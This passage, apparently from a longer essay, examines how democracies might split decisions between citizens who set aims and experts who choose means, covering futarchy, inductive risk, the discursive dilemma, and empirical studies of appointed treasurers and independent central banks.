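The alderman wanted residents to choose a measure and wanted survey experts to apply it. Some political theorists would organize a whole democracy this way. Citizens would decide what the government should aim for, and experts would decide how to achieve it. Nobody would need extra votes, because each group would decide only the questions it has some standing to answer.

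### Citizens in the driver's seat

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose the government's aims, the constraints it must respect in pursuing them, and the rates at which it may trade one aim for another when they conflict. Politicians, officials and experts then choose the means. He thinks citizens remain "in the driver's seat" as long as these people pursue the chosen aims faithfully.

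Voters must also specify the trade-off rates between their ends. If they ask only for both health and liberty, they haven't chosen between the strict and the mild epidemic policy, so their officials would have to set the weights themselves.

Christiano accepts that a citizen may recognize someone else as a better judge of aims. But people disagree so much about basic values, and about how to order them, that a modern society has no public standard for certifying such judges. If the state gave some people more votes anyway, the others could reasonably conclude that it cared less about their interests. Society does recognize experts on means, and citizens with jobs and families can't learn enough economics or toxicology to replace them.

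Few citizens would draw up their own list of aims. As Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, parties and civic associations would put together packages of aims, and citizens would choose among them much as customers do. Experts could also rule out an aim that conflicts with scientific findings.

Citizens then need a way to tell whether the experts are doing their job. Christiano relies partly on intermediaries who understand enough of what experts say to explain it to others. An economist can explain much of her reasoning to a policy analyst, who can explain what he understands to a politician or a well-informed journalist, who can explain it to voters. Christiano also relies on competition between rival parties and interest groups, whose experts gain by exposing one another's mistakes. If a party uses research that most scientists in the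 field consider worthless, somebody has a reason to point this out.

At first Christiano cared only whether such a system would serve citizens' aims. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need grounds for believing that it does. He now thinks the same arrangements can provide those grounds, because a voter who hears no alarm has some reason to think the science behind a policy isn't seriously deficient.

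This protection works better against junk science than against subtler problems. Christiano admits that citizens can't evaluate many disagreements among experts. The experts' silence is reassuring only if some of them would have gained by speaking up. If all the economists who advise the parties want the same thing, they may have no reason to correct one another, just as adding a second expert who shared the hydrologist's leanings would not have made her more honest.

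Ivanković worries about how citizens would choose the aims. Somebody has to word the choice, and framing effects could change the result, so he would count specialists in those effects among the experts a democracy has to deal with. He also mentions an example from Emma Bullock, in which a Muslim patient refuses an intravenous drip because he wrongly believes it would break his fast. The aim is the patient's own, but a religious scholar could correct his belief about what it requires.

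### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would replace the experts with a betting market. Under his proposal, which he calls futarchy, voters "would say what we want, but speculators would say how to get it" (Hanson 2013, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*). Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement.

Suppose parliament has defined welfare as an index from 0 to 100, and someone proposes a new policy. The market could work as follows:

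1. Traders buy and sell a contract that will pay $1 for each point on the index in ten years.
2. They trade it in two separate markets, one for the case in which the government adopts the policy and one for the case in which it doesn't.
3. The government adopts the policy if the contract costs more in the first market than in the second.
4. The exchange cancels all trades in the market for the case that didn't happen, and everyone there gets their money back.
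5. After ten years, the exchange pays the remaining traders according to the index.

If the contract costs $64 with the policy and $61 without it, the government adopts the policy. A trader who expects the index to reach 66 under the policy can buy at $64 for an expected profit of $2. Her purchase pushes the price toward her estimate. Traders who are often right get richer and can bet more next time, while those who are often wrong lose money. The market therefore gives more weight to better judges without any official having to measure their competence, although it also gives more weight to people who were rich to begin with.

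The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices estimate how high the index will be *if* the government adopts the policy, which can differ from how much the policy would raise it. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A bet on someone's survival should depend on her vitamin D level even if the vitamin has no effect.

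Suppose, for example, that in a severe flood the town's welfare will be 50 with a flood wall and 30 without one, and in a mild flood it will be 90 with a wall and 95 without. The council has a private forecast and will build only if it predicts a severe flood. Traders know this rule but haven't seen the forecast. The contract's price will be $50 conditional on the council building the wall and $95 conditional on it not building. The wall would raise welfare by 20 points in the only case in which the council would build it, but the prices make it appear to lower welfare by 45.

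*Decision Selection Bias* concedes that conditional estimates can differ from causal ones. But in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson argues that the bias arises only when someone learns something new after traders have set the prices, and that information then influences the decision. His remedy is to let insiders trade and to announce the time of a decision just before making it. If people who have seen a forecast of a severe flood can bet on it, the prices should move to about $50 with the wall and $30 without.

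Dynomight replies that putting the market in charge doesn't remove the problem. Suppose traders can buy contracts on two coins, each paying $1 if its coin lands heads. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. If traders expect to learn which is true of B before the market closes, they should pay almost $1 for a contract on it, because if it always lands tails, the organizers won't flip it and the traders will get their money back. When Bolton Bailey tried this with people, they bid the price of B far above that of A.

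With that market, the organizers still flip the right coin, because the price of B falls if the news is bad. The mistake becomes serious if the decision might come before the news. Suppose either is equally likely to come first, and B has only a 45 percent chance of being the good kind. The organizers will flip B in 72.5 percent of cases and get heads from it in 45 percent of all cases. A contract on B is therefore worth 45/72.5, or about 62 cents, which is more than a contract on A. If the decision comes first, the group flips B, with a 45 percent chance of heads, when A would have given it a 60 percent chance.

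Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in such cases. He suggests holding a market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. Dynomight proves that no change to the payouts alone can guarantee honest bids as long as low prices lead to cancellation. Both accept that making some decisions at random would give causal estimates, but a town that did this would sometimes skip a wall it needed. Hanson's remedy is plausible for a scheduled decision with few secrets, but a government responding to an emergency can't promise that nobody will learn anything between the last trade and the order.

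### What the trials have found

The first real tests have come from organizations that run blockchains and vote on how to spend their funds. From March to June 2025, one of them, Optimism, used a market to award five grants while its grants council separately chose five winners from the same 22 projects. The aim was to increase the value of the assets that users deposit with the projects. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people took part, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

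The market and the council agreed on two projects. The market's other three picks attracted about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's other three. However, one project accounted for most of this difference, and the council had come within one point of choosing it. The market chose the two best performers but also the worst. Its forecasts for its five winners added up to about $239 million, roughly $200 million too high. Participants bet play money, so they lost nothing by being too optimistic. A council member complained that the council had received little more than a list of names, though an organizer replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

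The trial didn't show that the grants caused the growth. According to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, the projects' performance before the grants seems to explain their performance afterward. This result illustrates Dynomight's objection in practice, because a project that would have grown anyway can be an excellent bet but a poor use of a grant.

Other evidence is thinner. The Uniswap Foundation announced a parallel experiment with real money in *Futarchy Meets Governance*. GnosisDAO members considered a pilot like those that two other blockchain groups, Kleros and Velora, had adopted. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) compared past decisions by an organization that funds medical research with those a market would have made, and found that they always agreed. But the researchers used no market. They estimated the results of each option themselves, already knowing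 how the votes had gone. All these organizations also have aims that are much easier to measure than national welfare.

### How much evidence is enough?

Christiano and Hanson both assume that people can settle factual questions without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't do this. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the danger of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

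Suppose a toxicologist must say whether a chemical is harmful, and officials will ban it if she says yes. Let F be the cost of banning a harmless chemical, M the cost of allowing a harmful one, and p the probability that it is harmful. A ban has the lower expected cost if

p > F/(F + M)

If allowing a harmful chemical is nine times as bad as banning a harmless one, a chemical should be banned when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 10 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Two toxicologists who both put the probability at 30 percent could therefore disagree about a ban because they weigh the mistakes differently.

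The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended value-free advice in 1956 by arguing that the toxicologist should report the 30 percent probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is the right one. Isaac Levi offered another defense in 1960, arguing that scientists can follow their discipline's standards of evidence without considering the practical consequences.

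Heather Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, gives an example in which these standards don't determine which assumption to use. Toxicologists often have to estimate the effect of a low dose from the known effect of a high one. They can assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, or that it disappears below some threshold. Both assumptions are simple and have some support from biochemistry. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives cancer to 10 percent of those exposed, and a million people will receive 1 unit. The first assumption predicts 1,000 cases, while the second predicts none if the threshold is above 1 unit. Scientists who worry more about cancer have a reason to use the first, and those who worry more about needless regulation have a reason to use the second.

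In this example, a value-free adviser still has a good answer, which is to report both figures and explain the assumption behind each. But Douglas points out that experts can't disclose every uncertainty. A toxicologist makes many smaller judgments before she has any figures to report, and no official could review them all.

Douglas thinks experts may consider the possible harm from a mistake when deciding how much evidence to demand, but may never treat their values as evidence. For example, someone deciding whether to shout "Fire!" in a crowded building should consider the dangers of a stampede and of waiting too long, but she shouldn't believe there is a fire because she wants the building to empty. Douglas suggests that one sign of bias is an expert's failure to change her mind when strong new evidence arrives.

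Douglas thinks this would make science less politicized, although some people fear the opposite. In the American debate over climate policy, people who feared the cost of abandoning fossil fuels demanded more proof than people who feared a hotter planet. The two sides argued about whether the science was certain, but Douglas thinks they should have argued openly about which mistake would be worse.

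Her argument shows that experts need values to do their work, but those values don't have to be their own. If voters say that missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the toxicologist can use that ratio. Christiano's division of labor can therefore still work, despite inductive risk, in the large decisions that voters hear about. In the many small ones, the expert has to guess what voters would want. NICE had similar trouble separating scientific judgments from social ones.

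### When the means matter in themselves

A town might vote to cut burglaries by half and leave the method to criminologists. The criminologists might find that the cheapest method is to put cameras on every street, or to detain people with long criminal records before they commit another crime. Many residents who voted for the goal would object, even if the method worked. They also care how the town reduces burglary, so the vote left some of their ends undecided.

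Christiano replies that citizens choose constraints as well as aims, so residents could vote to reduce burglaries without using preventive detention. He also holds that even a majority's decision loses its authority if it violates citizens' equal democratic or liberal rights or denies people a basic economic minimum.

Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* can accommodate such objections by letting the definition of welfare include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, apart from their other effects. Parliament could subtract five points from the welfare index if the state detains people who have committed no new crime. But traders would then favor detention whenever they expected it to add more than five points in other ways, which is the wrong result for anyone who thinks such detention is always wrong. An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because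 every policy with even a tiny chance of leading to a wrongful detention would look infinitely bad. A flat ban, which Christiano's constraints allow, represents this view better.

Neither answer helps with methods that nobody thought of before the vote. Residents may not know what they think of a new kind of surveillance until someone proposes it, as with Oregon's commissioners and the tooth caps. The practical remedy is to let experts propose means and then ask citizens or their representatives again. Citizens and experts then have to go back and forth, which takes more of the citizens' time than Christiano's arrangement was meant to require.

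### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even if values and facts separate perfectly, voting on them separately can lead to a different decision from voting on the policy. Christian List, in *Collective Wisdom*, takes an example from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789, the French Constituent Assembly had to decide whether parliament should have one chamber or two. In simplified form, the Assembly had three groups of about equal size. Reactionaries wanted to destabilize the regime, while moderates and radicals wanted to stabilize it. Only the radicals thought a second chamber would destabilize it.

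| | Is a stable regime desirable? | Would two chambers make it stable? | Should there be two chambers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactionary** | No | Yes | No |
| **Moderate** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Radical** | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent, since it wants two chambers only if it answers yes to both of the other questions. But a majority accepts the value premise, a majority accepts the factual premise, and a majority rejects the policy that follows from them. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma.

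Other voting methods don't easily avoid this problem. Franz Dietrich and List proved that when questions are connected in certain ways, a procedure must always copy one person's answers or always reverse them if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions, answers every question, decides each question by the same rule using only the opinions on that question, and never gives contradictory answers. The Assembly could have required more than a two-thirds majority for every answer, but with these three equal groups it would then have decided nothing.

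That leaves two procedures. Under conclusion-based voting, members vote only on the policy, as the Assembly did when it rejected two chambers. Under premise-based voting, they vote on the reasons, and those votes determine the policy. Premise-based voting would have given France two chambers if everyone had voted honestly on the reasons.

Voting on the premises is much more accurate than voting on the conclusion when both premises are factual. Suppose both are true, and each of 101 voters has an independent 65 percent chance of being right about each. Only about 42 percent of voters will accept both, so a majority will support the right conclusion only about 6 percent of the time. If they vote on each premise instead, the group will reach the right conclusion more than 99 percent of the time. Even a well-informed group may therefore do badly if it votes only on the conclusion.

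Letting members specialize can improve the result further. List considers 20 people who are each right 60 percent of the time about each of two premises. If they all vote on both premises, the majority is right about each one 75.5 percent of the time. If they split into two groups of ten, and specializing makes each person right 70 percent of the time, each group is right about its own premise 85 percent of the time. The chance of getting both premises right rises from 57 to 72 percent.

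These figures support leaving factual premises to specialists, but they don't apply to a value premise that has no right answer. The case for letting everyone decide that premise has to rest on fairness, as in Christiano's argument.

Voting on reasons also gives people a motive to lie. The reactionaries could have stopped the second chamber by pretending to think it wouldn't stabilize the regime, and the radicals could have done so by pretending not to want stability. A vote on the policy alone gave both groups what they wanted if they voted honestly. Voting on reasons also gives power to whoever decides which questions count as premises.

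In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List describes a further problem with voting on reasons. Suppose all three members of a legislature want to protect a natural habitat, one for its beauty, another for its rare species and the third for its religious significance, and each rejects the other two reasons. Every reason loses by two votes to one, so under premise-based voting the habitat stays unprotected although everyone wants to protect it. List notes that some people would also be offended if the state's official reason for protecting the habitat were respect for God's creation. However, people who lose a vote may be entitled to a reason, and a government that never settles on reasons can't easily keep its decisions consistent.

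### When everyone gets the last word on something

Christiano's arrangement resembles premise-based voting, with citizens deciding the value premise and experts the factual one. It can lead to a policy that nobody supports. Suppose a government should impose a curfew during an epidemic only if health matters more than liberty and the curfew would save many lives.

| | Does health matter more than liberty? | Would a curfew save many lives? | Should there be a curfew? |
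|---|---|---|---|
| **Citizens** | Yes | No | No |
| **Epidemiologists** | No | Yes | No |
| **Each group decides its own question** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The citizens decide questions of value and the epidemiologists decide questions of fact, so there must be a curfew, even though everyone opposes it.

Dietrich and List proved in 2008 that this is a general problem. Suppose at least two people or groups each have the last word on some question, and the questions are suitably connected. Then no procedure that accepts every combination of consistent opinions can always respect these rights, follow unanimous judgments and avoid contradicting itself. The result generalizes Amartya Sen's 1970 paradox about individual liberty and applies equally to two experts. If a geologist thinks the rock under a dam is sound but nobody will buy the electricity, and an economist thinks the reverse, both reject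 the dam, even though the geologist's verdict on the rock and the economist's verdict on demand together support it.

The conflict disappears if people defer to one another. Citizens who believed the epidemiologists about the effects of a curfew would want one, given their own values. They oppose it because of a factual mistake, if the epidemiologists are right, and the epidemiologists oppose it because of a value that the public doesn't share. The unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence against the curfew than it seems. Still, a government that imposes the curfew will be enforcing a rule that no one thinks it should have made. Christiano's chain of people who can explain the experts' reasons matters most here, because citizens will go along with the policy only if somebody convinces them that it would work.

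### Four roles for scientists

Pielke advises scientists to decide which role they are playing and tell people. He distinguishes four roles, which The New Atlantis describes and the table applies to the curfew.

| Role | What an epidemiologist in this role would do | What she delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Studies how the disease spreads and takes no part in the decision | Findings |
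| Science arbiter | Answers officials' factual questions, such as how many lives a curfew would save | Findings |
| Issue advocate | Argues for or against a curfew | A recommendation, with findings to support it |
| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Sets out several options, including milder ones, and what each would do to health and liberty | Findings about every option |

Pielke thinks a democracy needs all four roles but has too few honest brokers. Their task is to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice," leaving others to narrow it by their own values. Open advocates fit this arrangement better than stealth ones, because listeners who know what an advocate wants can discount the advice.

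The law can also turn an arbiter's finding into a recommendation. The law professor Jonathan Adler, who wrote the review in The New Atlantis, thinks Pielke overlooks this. Under the American Clean Air Act, he explains, the Environmental Protection Agency must regulate a pollutant once it finds that the pollutant endangers public health. In the 1970s it therefore had to spend resources on lead from smelters, although people knew most of the danger came from cars. When a finding triggers a policy automatically, people who oppose the policy have to attack the finding. The scientist who decides how much evidence is enough then in effect decides the policy, which is the situation Rudner described.

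The honest broker makes value judgments too, since she can't list every option or every effect. If she omits the option of paying infected people to stay home, officials may never consider it. Pielke places more hope in institutions, such as the US National Academies, than in individual scientists. Such institutions can bring together people with different scientific and political views, and a member who favors an option is likely to notice if a colleague leaves it out.

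## When have appointed experts done better than voters or elected representatives?

Appointed judges, central bankers and some regulators make decisions themselves, whereas an honest broker sets out the options and leaves the choice to someone else. Voters can't remove these officials for decisions they dislike. Economists have modeled when this arrangement should work, and a few studies have compared appointed and elected officials doing the same job.

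### The popular choice and the right one

In *The Politician and the Judge*, the economists Maskin and Tirole (2004) imagine a society that makes two decisions in turn, each between two options. All its voters want the same thing, but they aren't sure which option will deliver it. They favor the option more likely to do so, called the popular option. Officials know which option is better for the voters, but some have different aims and would choose the other one.

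If voters decide directly, the popular option wins both times. An appointed official, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge, does what she wants both times. A politician makes the first decision, and then voters choose whether she or a newcomer makes the second.

If an elected official cares more about keeping her job than about the decision, she always picks the popular option, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. Her knowledge goes unused, and the voters learn nothing about her aims. If she cares more about the decision, she follows her own aims. The voters then re-elect her only if she chose the popular option, because that makes it more likely that she wants what they want.

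Suppose 70 percent of officials share the voters' aims. The table gives the average number of right decisions out of two.

| Who decides | Popular option is right 60% of the time | Popular option is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Voters directly | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Appointed official | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Politician who panders | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Politician who follows her own aims | 1.44 | 1.53 |
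| Politician whose results voters are likely to see before the election | 1.70 | 1.70 |

A pandering politician is never the best choice, because she copies the voters in the first decision and does as she likes in the second, so her score is always halfway between theirs and the judge's. But her desire for re-election is useful if voters will probably find out before the election whether she chose well. Even a politician whose aims differ from the voters' then makes the right first decision. If she values her job twice as much as getting her way, the chance that voters will find out only has to be better than even.

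The judge therefore does better than the politician when the public knows little, results are slow to appear and politicians badly want to stay in office. The advantage grows if officials have to study a question before they know the answer, because a politician who plans to do the popular thing gains nothing from studying. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions suit appointed officials, but that these officials should have less discretion than politicians because voters can't keep or remove a judge based on her choices.

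They describe issues that are "largely matters of basic values" as familiar ones, on which voters already have a good idea of what they want. Specialized knowledge adds less on such issues, so a direct vote does better in the model. This is plausible for someone who has thought about abortion for years and knows what she believes. But voters disagree about abortion, and the basic model assumes that they all want the same thing.

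### When the majority is the danger

In a second version of the model, the majority and the minority want different options, and both know it. The majority's option is usually better for society as a whole, but sometimes it hurts the minority more than it helps the majority.

Suppose the gain is 1 unit, the loss is 3 units, and politicians don't pander. Of the available officials, 40 percent side with the majority, 20 percent side with the minority, and 40 percent choose whatever is best overall. The average result per decision is as follows.

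| How often the majority's option is better overall | Voters directly | Politician | Appointed official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.60 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Maskin and Tirole suggest reading the US Constitution as a way to tell these situations apart. If a decision affects a constitutional right, a minority is more likely to be in danger, and the decision goes to judges with life tenure. Otherwise it stays with elected politicians.

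The judge's advantage here comes from her independence, not her expertise, because everyone already knows who wants what. The calculation also needs a common measure of gains and losses, which people who disagree about values may reject. On abortion, for example, one side thinks the group in danger is pregnant women and the other thinks it is the unborn, so they would disagree about when the judge should step in.

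### Winning an election and making a name

Maskin and Tirole's judge acts on her convictions because nobody can reward or punish her. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) instead assumes that appointed officials, such as central bank governors, want their colleagues and future employers to think they are talented. Politicians only need to look better than the average challenger.

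In one model, results depend on talent, effort and luck, which outsiders can't observe separately. Every improvement in results raises an appointed governor's reputation a little, but an elected politician gains from an improvement only if it is enough to get him re-elected.

The governor has the most reason to work hard when some people are much better at the job than others, because good results are then strong evidence of talent. The politician has less reason to work hard in that case, because the election depends more on his talent, which he can't change. Suppose luck typically shifts results by 1 unit. If talent typically varies by 0.5 units, an extra unit of effort raises the governor's estimated talent by 0.20 units, while extra effort raises the politician's chance of re-election at a rate of about 36 percentage points per unit. If talent varies by 2 units, the figures are 0.80 units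 and about 18 percentage points. If a one-unit rise in estimated talent is worth as much to the governor as certain re-election is to the politician, the politician works harder when talent varies by 0.5 units, and the governor works harder when it varies by 2.

Alesina and Tabellini infer that difficult technical tasks should go to officials. They admit that foreign policy doesn't fit well, since it is also difficult but politicians usually keep control of it.

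Redistribution changes the comparison between politicians and appointed officials. Suppose a policymaker produces a cake for three voters to share. A politician needs only two votes, so he gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. His two supporters can't be sure that a challenger would include them, so they may re-elect him even if the cake is small, which lets him work less. An official whose reputation depends on the size of the cake still has a reason to make it large. If she also has reliable instructions to divide it equally, the voters do better with her. If she might divide it arbitrarily, cautious voters may prefer the politician, because he gives something to at least two of them.

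Alesina and Tabellini cite a study by Stuti Khemani of two Indian commissions that distribute money among the states. The independent commission's transfers matched goals such as poverty relief more closely than the transfers made by the commission of politicians. But somebody had to set those goals first, and people with different ideas of justice may disagree about them.

The lack of independent tax agencies is poor evidence that they would work badly. In the model, deciding who gets what helps politicians stay in office, so they would refuse to give up that power even if voters would be better off if they did.

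Politicians could keep the decision and ask the officials for advice, but as the flood-wall model showed, advice can fail to convey much of what an expert knows. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, add that a more competent adviser may be less forthcoming. A leader who trusts an adviser's evidence will act on it more boldly, so an adviser who prefers the status quo has a reason to withhold it.

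### Tucker's conditions

Neither model says much about whether an unelected official has the right to decide. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, took up that question in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. He argued that legislators should hand a policy to an independent agency only under conditions that include these:

- They can state the goal clearly.
- The public's preferences about it are fairly stable, and failure would impose a serious cost on society.
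- Politicians would have trouble committing themselves to the policy if they kept control of it.
- People have good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge its performance.
- The agency won't have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

Tucker also wanted the legislature to be able to supervise the agency. Experts do not meet these conditions just by knowing more than politicians. If politicians could be relied on to follow good advice, they could hire the experts as advisers and still make the decision themselves.

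The condition about gains and losses is the hardest to apply. A rise in interest rates helps savers and hurts people with large mortgages, so a central bank forbidden to affect the distribution of income could not act at all. The condition makes sense only if it forbids the bank to choose its policy to favor one of these groups. Even then, people may disagree about whether a choice is major.

### The price of a city's debt

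City treasurers are a good test of the models because their work has an obvious measure, the interest the city pays on its debt. In California, the council, not the treasurer, decides how much the city borrows and what it spends the money on. Once the council has decided, nearly every resident would rather pay less interest than more.

Whalley (2013), in *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers*, compared cities that elected their treasurers with cities that appointed them. The cities with elected treasurers also had more debt and poorer residents, which makes lenders charge more, so a simple comparison would mislead. He therefore also used referendums on whether to switch from election to appointment. Cities where the switch narrowly passed should resemble cities where it narrowly failed, except in how they choose a treasurer.

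The January 2010 version of Whalley's study covers 36 referendums in 31 cities on switching to appointed treasurers. Ten of the referendums passed. After the switch, average interest rates were 19 to 23 percent lower, which would save a typical city about $8 per resident a year. This gap did not exist before the votes. The saving came mainly from refinancing old debt when market rates fell, which takes attention and skill. The appointed treasurers were no better at selling new debt cheaply.

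The size of the effect is uncertain because only ten referendums succeeded. One version of the calculation estimated it at 0.89 percentage points of interest, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. In a revision later that year, Whalley estimated the reduction at 20 to 29 percent. Chicago Policy Review's *IOU* gives 20 to 22 percent for the close referendums in the published version, whose full sample covered 352 cities.

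The study doesn't separate the effect of better incentives from that of better candidates. An elected treasurer usually needs only to live in the city and have no criminal conviction, while a council can recruit a finance graduate from elsewhere. Whalley also warns against applying the result to less technical policies. Still, the comparison is about as good as anyone could expect, and the appointed experts did better. The elected council still decided what the city borrowed for.

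### Central banks and inflation

A government may sincerely promise low inflation and still be tempted to break its word. Once workers and employers have agreed on wages, a little unexpected inflation makes labor cheaper and can raise employment before an election. If workers foresee this, they demand higher wages in advance, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

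In the flood-wall model, any difference between the hydrologist's values and the council's was a disadvantage, but Rogoff's banker is useful partly because her values are different. People who know that she won't give in to the temptation can safely agree to lower wages. Many governments followed his advice and still do. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, cite a count of 35 reforms after 2016 that made central banks more independent and seven that made them less so, although other research has found many reversals in the past two decades.

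Using an index of central banks' legal independence in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) estimate in *Long run inflation* that moving from the least to the most independent quarter of the index eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 points in developing ones. The effect takes years to build, which fits the idea that people have to learn to trust the bank.

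Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, found no clear effect. They estimated what inflation in 60 countries would have been in 2010 if all of them had had legally independent central banks from 1998 to 2008, and compared it with the estimate if none had. In their main analysis the difference was 0.01 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.48 to 1.50. Their largest estimate was that independence reduced inflation by 0.61 points. They couldn't rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

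The two results conflict less than they appear to. Baumann and colleagues studied a calm period in which median inflation was about 4 percent, so independence had less inflation to reduce. They also left out many countries with wars or weak institutions, and they classed each bank as either independent or not, while the larger study used a graded index. The evidence is compatible with independence having a large benefit in countries with serious inflation and a small one elsewhere.

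Reverse causation complicates all these estimates. Research cited by Baumann and colleagues found that the biggest reforms between 1990 and 2003 tended to happen in countries with high inflation. Very high inflation often falls without reform, so comparing the years before and after a reform can overstate its effect. Voters who have lived through high inflation may also demand both an independent bank and a government that controls its spending. The International Monetary Fund often makes central bank reform a condition of a loan, along with other policies that reduce inflation.

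*Inflation and central bank independence* concludes that inflation and independence affect each other, but that greater independence still goes with lower inflation. Athanasopoulos and colleagues checked their results with an instrument, something that makes reform more likely and affects inflation only through reform, and their estimates held up. This is reassuring if the instrument is good, but Baumann and colleagues report that earlier researchers had trouble finding strong enough instruments.

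A central bank's legal independence may also be a poor guide to its actual independence. Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, in *Independent Central Banks*, found that appointments of governors became more politically motivated as laws protected central banks' independence more strongly, especially after major reforms. A government that can no longer give the governor orders has more reason to appoint someone who will do what it wants anyway. Political appointments were associated with worse inflation, so studies that measure independence only by the law may understate the benefits of actual independence.

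Central banks also produce some of this research. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports a study published by the European Central Bank, in which the average reform between 1990 and 2020 raised credibility by 6 percent after ten years. The study measured credibility by how close inflation stayed to the bank's official target. The European Central Bank has an interest in that conclusion, but such interests don't explain every finding, since one of the three researchers who found no clear effect worked at the Swiss National Bank.

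Even if we knew exactly how central bank independence affects inflation, we wouldn't know whether independent central banks make better decisions overall. If keeping inflation low puts some people out of work for a year, people with different values may disagree about whether it was worth it. Britain partly addresses this problem by having politicians set the inflation target and the Bank of England set interest rates. The Bank can then be judged only on whether it hits the target politicians chose.

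### Decisions that nobody can score

Researchers could compare treasurers by interest costs and central banks by inflation, because both can be measured and most people want them low. Choosing a measure is already harder for electricity regulators. Maskin and Tirole mention research by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showing that household electricity is cheaper in American states that elect their regulators. Elected regulators therefore did better at keeping current bills low, but appointed regulators may have done better at keeping the supply reliable if low prices leave too little money to maintain the power lines.

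The political theorist Jason Brennan has proposed a council of experts with the power to veto laws. Citizens would vote on what members must know, and anyone who passed a difficult exam could join. *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (Vandamme 2019) replies that experts may do better than the public by some criteria and worse by others, so it isn't enough to say that they make "right decisions." Vandamme proposes two criteria that he thinks everyone can accept. A government should choose means that achieve its ends, and it should not favor some people's fundamental interests over others' for arbitrary reasons. He argues that a council might meet the first criterion and still fail the second, because the people it neglected couldn't vote its members out.

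Vandamme's argument is a good reason not to judge an institution by its technical skill alone. But his second criterion doesn't settle the hardest disputes. Both sides in the abortion debate can say they want the law to respect everyone's fundamental interests, because they disagree about whether "everyone" includes a fetus.

Researchers can't score experts on a contest of values without first choosing a standard, just as they can't test voters on economic growth without one. The record of appointed experts is therefore limited to tasks where people already agree on what counts as success. Good results on those tasks are no evidence of how well or badly experts would decide on abortion.

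### Where economists and the public disagree

Researchers can survey people on disputed questions without deciding who is right. They measure how far apart two groups are and then try to work out why.

In 2013 the economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the views of a panel of leading American economists with those of a representative sample of the public. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the groups by an average of 35 percentage points. For example, about 93 percent of the economists but only 23 percent of the public agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to reduce emissions than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars. About 11 percent of the economists and 76 percent of the public thought that requiring the government to "buy American" would help manufacturing employment.

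Both statements are about what a policy would do, so a difference in values alone shouldn't produce such large gaps. Sapienza and Zingales found that political ideology and personal characteristics explained only part of the difference, which was largest where economists agreed most. Telling people what the economists thought hardly changed their answers, even though that pattern suggests a gap in knowledge. Sapienza and Zingales suspected that the two groups were making different assumptions. An economist may assume that the government would return the revenue from a carbon tax to taxpayers. Someone who doesn't trust the government to do that may call the tax expensive without misunderstanding the economics.

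The survey therefore can't distinguish ignorance from distrust. Its panel was also a small group of prominent economists at leading universities, who may agree partly because of their shared training. Showing that their answers are correct would take other evidence, such as studies of what happened after governments adopted these policies.

Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang tested whether economists judge claims by their content alone. In an experiment first reported in 2019, 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated their agreement with the same statements on economic topics, but Javdani and Chang randomly changed the names attached to them. Agreement fell by about 7 percent on average when a statement seemed to come from someone outside the mainstream of the profession, even though 82 percent of the participants said that people should judge a claim by its content and not by its author. For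 example, economists agreed less with a criticism of the misuse of mathematics in economics when they saw the name of its real author, John Maynard Keynes, than when they saw Kenneth Arrow's.

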